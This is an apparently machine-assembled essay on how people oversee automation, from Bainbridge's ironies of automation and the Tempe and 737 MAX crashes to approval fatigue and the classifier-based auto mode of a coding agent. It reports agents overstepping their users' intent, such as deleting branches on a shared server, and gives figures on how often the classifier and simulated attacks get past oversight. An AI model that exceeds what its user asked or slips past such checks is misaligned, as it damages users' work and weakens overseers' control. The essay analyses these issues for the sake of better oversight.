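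The senator's office also asked why the car followed unsafe advice after the companies had promised that their cars would ignore such advice. The car probably followed it because it did not conflict with anything the car had detected with confidence. The lane ahead was apparently clear, and the car had asked about the bus because its own assessment was uncertain.

Waymo's school-bus problem is larger than this one answer. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again too early, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Waymo had already updated the software by mid-November, so the January incident happened after the fix. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, and most of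 the violations it is examining also came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Better training for agents would not prevent violations that the software committed alone, and it is not yet public how many of them there were.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, do better around school buses than human drivers, and had caused no collision in the incidents under investigation. It also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year, compared with about two dozen by its own cars. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, gives a rough estimate in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars are perhaps ten times worse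 than human drivers. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus rather than raw totals, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. Neither side has published the data needed for this.

In September 2026 the NTSB's findings were still preliminary. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

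### What the companies will not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars need help. May Mobility wrote that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial, because the car resolves most of them before an agent answers, and said that requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional instead reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at driving around obstacles, but it does not show that they need help less often, because the share of interactions concerning obstacles can fall even if the total number of interactions rises.

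The companies are right that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives, because a cautious car may ask about things that a reckless one gets wrong without asking. But no one can judge whether there are enough agents without that number. Waymo itself tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and at the San Francisco hearing it declined to give even the ratio of agents to cars in operation.

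Its published figures do set an upper limit on how much help the cars get from people. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents never paused, that would come to less than two minutes of human attention per ride. The agents could not be secretly driving the whole fleet, but they could give three 30-second answers on every trip, so the fleet could still need help often.

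Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of the lane. Waymo says it has used the tool only in training. TÜV SÜD, an outside firm, audited the remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that it follows the industry's code of practice. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but the blackout happened in December of the same year.

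The companies' main defence is that the car drives safely with or without advice. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million miles. Those miles include any help the agents gave, so the figure measures the safety of the car and its agents together and doesn't show that the car would be as safe alone. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the public should judge the safety of that combination, and the figure partly meets this demand.

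EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for robotaxi fleets after cars blocked first responders there. Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for agents' locations, qualifications and acceptable latency, and impose reporting duties.

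Limits on where agents work and on signal delay would have done little in either city. The Austin agent was already in the United States, and the cars in San Francisco were waiting for an agent to become available, which took far longer than any signal delay. The reporting duties could be more useful if they cover how often cars send requests for help, how long they wait for an answer and how often that answer is wrong.

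## People who supervise automation

A remote assistant receives a question when there is a problem, but a pilot using autopilot, or a driver whose car steers itself, has to notice the problem unprompted. Either may then have to take over a job the machine has done for hours while also dealing with what has just gone wrong.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people supervise automation badly. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the rare and difficult cases. They used to prepare for those cases by doing the routine work every day, but the machine now does that work, so they get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator.

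Operators who supervise automation lose their manual skills first. An experienced operator can move a chemical process to a new temperature smoothly, with few adjustments. A beginner misjudges the size and timing of the adjustments, so the temperature overshoots and swings around the target. This judgment also fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a year may set the process swinging when she takes over. She then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from her own corrections.

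The supervising operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research on vigilance to argue that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder, because the plant uses a computer to process more factors than a person can, and faster. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Good automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks, the controller pumps in more liquid and the level stays normal until the pump reaches its limit.

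Bainbridge supported her argument with few measurements, and some of its steps are more convincing than others. Psychologists have since tested several of these steps.

### Complacency

*Complacency* in this field means checking a machine less often than its record justifies. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The share it caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

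After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. This was true even when the constant reliability was low. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

That last result makes it harder to call the supervisor complacent. Someone with three tasks has good reason to spend less time on the one that a machine is already doing. Whether she spends too little depends on how often the machine fails and how serious a missed failure would be, so a low detection rate alone does not show that she does. The experiment does show that an employer who gives a supervisor other work because the automation seems to leave her idle may make her worse at supervising it.

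### Silence and false instructions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation, or to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without checking adequately. It leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

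Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students that measured both. The students kept a cursor on a moving target, reported when their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automatic aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

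| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Total score out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3%. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The group with the aid still scored higher overall. The totals probably understate its lead, because they add up only if the other group received full marks for the six wrong instructions it never saw.

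The aid prevented about 11 ordinary errors and caused about six new ones. It was therefore worth having unless the new errors did, on average, more than 1.8 times as much harm as the ones it prevented. An aid that helps a clerk sort post could easily be worth having by this measure, but one that occasionally prompts a pilot to shut down a healthy engine may not be.

The students put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they still obeyed most of its wrong instructions, so excessive faith does not explain these errors very well. Some may not have looked at the gauges. Others may have looked but gave the computer more weight, or looked without taking in what they saw. Skitka, interviewed for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), attributed much of the effect to people taking shortcuts. The article also compares it to the way people make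 less effort when they share a task.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in such tests tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been present, so a pilot who is asked by an investigator whether she checked may give a sincere but wrong answer.

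### Losing the picture

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around her, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mostly to the change from working actively to receiving information passively. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

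The part of the work that the machine takes over also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a demanding control task in which the computer could monitor, generate options, choose between them or carry out the choice. While everything worked, performance benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but after a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

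Researchers studying automated cars measure *takeover time*, usually from the moment the car signals the driver to take over until the driver steers, brakes or retakes the wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and were faster if the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover.

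The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because many drivers need longer. The variation between drivers also grew with the average, so conditions that add a little time for most people add a lot for some. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people who took over in a simulator without any urgency needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Takeover time measures how soon a driver has hold of the wheel, and is little guide to when she understands the traffic, which can be later.

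The evidence on cars that a driver must supervise constantly is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload in these cars, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road are also mixed.

### A trade-off in dispute

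*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) argues that as a system becomes more capable and reliable, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to take over successfully. The paper calls this general problem an automation conundrum.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined 18 experiments to see whether the benefits of automation come with drawbacks. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had less to do, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely when the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. A system that recommends surgery is therefore riskier in this respect than one that only marks a suspicious spot on a scan.

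Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings carry over to complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported finding no sign of the predicted trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. These operators had years of training and worked in crews, with procedures and many displays to rely on, whereas a student who learned a task an hour ago has little besides the automation.

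However, experiments with professional crews are usually small because few crews are available, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The control-room results are good evidence against a universal law, but much weaker evidence that a given control room is safe from the effect.

Older experiments also found that automation's effect on performance depends on the job. Bainbridge cites one in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a simulated cockpit where they had many other tasks. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when outside conditions were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they didn't have to fly it while planning. To find out whether automation will make operators in a particular plant perform worse, engineers have to test those operators on simulations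 of real failures.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge expected operators to lose their manual skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found those skills rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed. These results support Bainbridge's claim that knowledge fades from disuse more than her claim that operators get worse at judging the size and timing of their control movements.

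The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

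A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study did not assign patients at random. After the AI arrived, doctors examined some patients with it and some without, and these groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not capture. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is below the rate before they had it. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, so something besides lost skill had probably changed as well.

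Even if the AI caused the whole drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have come to expect a box on the screen and searched less actively when the AI was off. That habit might disappear after a week without the AI, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Only a study that follows the same doctors after they stop using the system could distinguish the two explanations. Mitchell and colleagues extend the worry about fading skills to people who oversee AI agents.

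### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and still had room to stop. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous track, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

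The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a crash was imminent. It then delayed its response for one second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to brake. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so the operator was the only real safeguard.

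The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, which was playing a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

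In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which used one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could stop each push with a switch on the control column, but MCAS began again five seconds later. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same function brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing another 157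 people.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they had trained for, and cut the power to the motor that moves it. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cites a Boeing document that put a typical reaction at about four seconds and found that one slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. Crews had to react within that time even though their manuals did not mention MCAS.

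The faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Four seconds might have been a fair estimate of pilots' response time without these other warnings. The NTSB concluded in a 2019 safety recommendation that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other warnings. The tests therefore measured how quickly pilots solve the problem with most of the confusion removed. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

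Cutting power to the stabiliser motor was not always enough. The Ethiopian crew cut it, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit and had both hands free.

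Bainbridge's argument only partly explains these crashes. The crews were not bored and had noticed at once that something was wrong, but they knew nothing about the machine they were trying to counteract.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can protect a technical system much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. When the system fails, blame falls on the nearest person, who had limited control over its behaviour, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including Three Mile Island, where operators had acted on a misleading lamp.

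Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the danger of making human overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They hold that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control for her action to have an effect. These two requirements give a fairly practical test of whether an overseer deserves the blame.

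The operator in Tempe had a brake pedal and could have seen the road ahead if she had been watching, so she was not blameless. If there was an injustice, it was that she faced a criminal charge and Uber did not. The company had chosen to leave one person alone for hours with a system that seldom required her to intervene, decades after experiments had shown how people behave in that position.

The MAX pilots fit Elish's description more closely. At a congressional hearing in May 2019, Representative Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped, but that view did not prevail. It took two crashes and several public inquiries for blame to move back to the manufacturer. The official investigations examined the crews' mistakes but put great weight on the aircraft's design and its approval, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal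 charge. The only individual prosecutors tried was a former Boeing technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

### What helps

Telling people about automation bias has a limited effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because a trained person can question an instruction when it appears, but has nothing to question when the automation gives no alert. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

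Practice at manual control has better support. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or in a simulator if that is impossible. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, found that people noticed more of the automation's failures after ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session. This is a simple form of *adaptive automation*, in which the division of work between person and machine changes over time. More ambitious versions respond to the operator's workload. In an early experiment Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions whenever the operator's queue of tasks grew too long. The danger is that operators may not know which tasks are currently theirs.

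Operators can't use a simulator to rehearse unforeseen faults, so their training has to cover general problem-solving as well as drills. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most reliable automation may need the most expensive training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

Driver monitoring uses a camera or a sensor in the steering wheel to check that the driver is attentive, but it can make drivers watch the road without making them ready to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drove into it while looking at it. Some had assumed that the car would avoid it. Monitoring could well have saved Elaine Herzberg,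 since the operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, but it cannot detect that an attentive driver is waiting for the car to act.

Bainbridge thought the response to failures that develop within seconds had to be automatic. If engineers could not make it reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The changes that returned the 737 MAX to service in 2020 mostly follow this reasoning. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, it acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can no longer overpower the pilots. Regulators also required simulator training, but a pilot now has to do much less in the first four seconds.

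## Approving what AI systems propose to do

A *coding agent*, an AI agent that writes and tests software, can ask its user for approval before it acts, so that she doesn't have to notice trouble unprompted, as a pilot does. This puts her in the loop in the strict sense, and her problem is the number of requests she has to answer.

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to find out why an online shop shows the wrong delivery dates. The agent searches the shop's code, changes a line, runs the tests, reads an error message, installs a missing package and runs the tests again. It does much of this with the same operating system commands a programmer would type. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The program pauses and shows the user the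 command, and she can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the program not to ask about such commands again.

The program makes many requests because a command can do almost anything, from listing files to erasing them, so it has to ask about every command that nobody has marked as safe. Most requests are harmless because most programming work is. But a dangerous command can look ordinary. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Programmers delete branches all the time, so a user would have caught the problem only by noticing that these were on the shared server.

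### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex. This is usually called *approval fatigue*, a loss of attention from receiving many requests for approval, nearly all of them harmless.

The approval rate alone can't show that users have stopped reading. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands, and a user who approves 97% is refusing too many. When harmful commands are this rare, a careful user and one who approves without reading can have nearly the same approval rate.

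Anthropic contrasts the 3% figure with how users respond when the agent presents a plan before starting work. They reject 39% of plans, so they are evidently willing to disagree with an agent. But users may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, and once they have agreed to a plan, they have little reason to object to the commands that carry it out. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% would therefore exist even if users read every plan and command in full.

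Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

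### One dangerous command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could actually run. Anthropic also put the same commands to its *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

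| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

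Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more (the top row) than the 937 the classifier blocked alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, presumably because the commands it missed looked less dangerous to people too.

It is less clear how well the testers' figures describe people at work, because the testers had no project of their own at stake. Someone who approves a destructive command in an environment built for a study may reasonably, and here correctly, assume that nothing of value is at risk. She would probably look harder at a command that could erase her employer's database. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these commands were chosen to be obvious. These influences have opposite effects, and the study had no group working on its own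 code to show which is stronger.

The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end. It resembles the decline that Mackworth found in people watching a dial. But Anthropic doesn't state whether the dangerous command appeared at random times. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may simply have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from earlier work, not understood the command, or not cared about a test environment.

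The vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic paid for the study and published it to justify a change to its own product. In a commentary on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) fully accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He also points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

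Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Because these are percentages of flagged sessions only, comparing overall harm also requires knowing how often each group was flagged. With hypothetical flagging rates of 1% for manual sessions and 3% for classifier sessions, such harm would have occurred in at least 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and at least 72 of every 100,000 classifier sessions, reversing the order. Without the real rates, nobody can tell which way of working did less harm overall. Users also chose their own settings, and those who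 approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

### A classifier in the approver's place

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode*, the setting that uses the classifier, the default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

In auto mode the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, while commands and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something it should block. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them.

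Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases. With the second check added, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the real cases. The designer again had to choose between false alarms and misses, and Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The 17% is nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

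In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" wants it to tidy a proposed code change, and hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A person reading the request would know what she meant, whereas the classifier has to infer it from a few messages. The classifier doesn't tire, but when it replaces the user, the loop no longer includes the only participant who knows the goal first-hand.

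Auto mode also changes her position in the loop. With manual approval, the agent stops if she leaves her desk, but in auto mode it continues unless the classifier blocks an action. She is therefore on the loop at best, and out of it if she is away. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks her. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking her for approval. She then has to judge a difficult case in work she hasn't been following, which is the position Bainbridge described in automated plants. She may well read these requests, because they are rarer and more likely to matter. Anthropic gives no figures on how well users answer them.

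A user who misreads a command endangers her own project, while a blind spot in the classifier is present in every session that relies on it. Attackers can try to exploit such blind spots. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, an outside firm's simulated attacks got past it less often, but 7% still succeeded. A correction to the classifier also reaches every user, whereas a warning to read carefully does not.

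Whether auto mode is worthwhile depends on who was approving the commands before. Someone who had switched off approval requests gains from any working check. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To do better than the classifier, a careful reader would need to stop more than about 85 of every 100 dangerous commands. Nobody has measured how many developers can do this. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage whether a person or the classifier approves a dangerous command.

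### How developers oversee agents

Approving commands one at a time is a small part of what experienced developers describe as oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 people who used coding agents at work, nearly all several times a week. Much of the developers' effort came before the agent started the job. They listed actions it must never take, wrote standing instructions, worked out a plan with it and split the job into pieces small enough to check.

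The developers seldom watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when corrected, and so would stop it and start again with a better instruction. The most discussed form of oversight was reviewing finished code, which was harder than reviewing code they had written themselves. One participant spent a good while working out how to change even a font size. The developers also felt they had to reread everything each time the agent fixed something, in case it had altered other parts.

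They coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar, which was when they were least able to catch its mistakes. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

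Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair for code quality, since a developer who finds a fault can reject the code before anyone uses it. The shortcuts protect much less against harmful actions. An agent may delete a customer database while making a correct repair and still pass every test, and a later review would come too late to prevent the deletion. Even with careful planning, dangerous commands therefore still need a check when the agent is about to run them.

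Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants gave their agents small, quick tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why they felt little need to watch. Agents have since taken on longer jobs, in which more can go wrong before anyone reviews the result.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond fatigue, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to judge its steps while pursuing her own task, and the steps arrive faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick judgments. Like Bainbridge's operators, she also loses practice in the skills she needs, and a beginner may never acquire them.

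In this argument, training can also make AI agents harder to oversee, a problem that Bainbridge's chemical plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. If tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will produce more such summaries and plans. The next version of the agent will then be harder to oversee, and its users will approve even more of what it proposes.

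The evidence for these steps is uneven. The decline within a session in Anthropic's study supports the claim about fatigue, but that fatigue may pass with rest, and the study doesn't show that people who oversee agents for months become worse at it. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' own accounts and on research into related activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They present the training loop as a possibility, and it remains one until somebody compares agents trained on careful approvals with agents trained on careless ones.

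Mitchell and colleagues also answer three opposing views. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. Anthropic's figures suggest that users are adapting, but many do it by turning approval requests off.

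Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs will give users what they need. But they object that an explanation can be wrong, can make people trust an agent more than they should, and takes attention to read when users already have too little to spare. Screen design also cannot make up for hours of approving proposals without a break.

The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems' goals reliably match those of their users. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this to be achievable, and that training on the ratings of weakened overseers would build their weaknesses into the system. This answer is weaker against the more modest view that one AI model can check another well enough to take over most of the approving. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks, but only for properties that can be checked without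 judgment. Anthropic's classifier goes beyond such checks because it has to judge whether the user would have agreed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies that aim to keep the person thinking. Overseers might write down their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions as one batch, take enforced breaks, or regularly do the work without AI. An employer could also plant known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did once per session, and give overseers who miss them a break or new training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against staff. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike the added effort, and developers who can switch off an approval request can probably get around a compulsory pause.

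### Four conditions and a button

These remedies address different weaknesses, and a scheme from philosophy and psychology helps to tell them apart. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at this if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have *causal power*, the ability to change the system or its effects, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm. She must also have *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, and *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

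An approval button gives its user real causal power, since the command doesn't run if she refuses. Sterz and colleagues contrast this power with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. But the user controls only one step at a time. The agent may try to reach the same result with another command, and if she approves a request to run a script, she approves everything in it.

Epistemic access is harder to get, because the user sees the text of a command beside the button but not the command's consequences. To judge whether those old branches should be deleted, she has to know which of them are on the server and whether a colleague still needs them. Finding out might take her a minute, which would add up to an hour and forty minutes at 100 requests a day. A plan in ordinary language is easier to judge, which may be another reason users reject so many plans.

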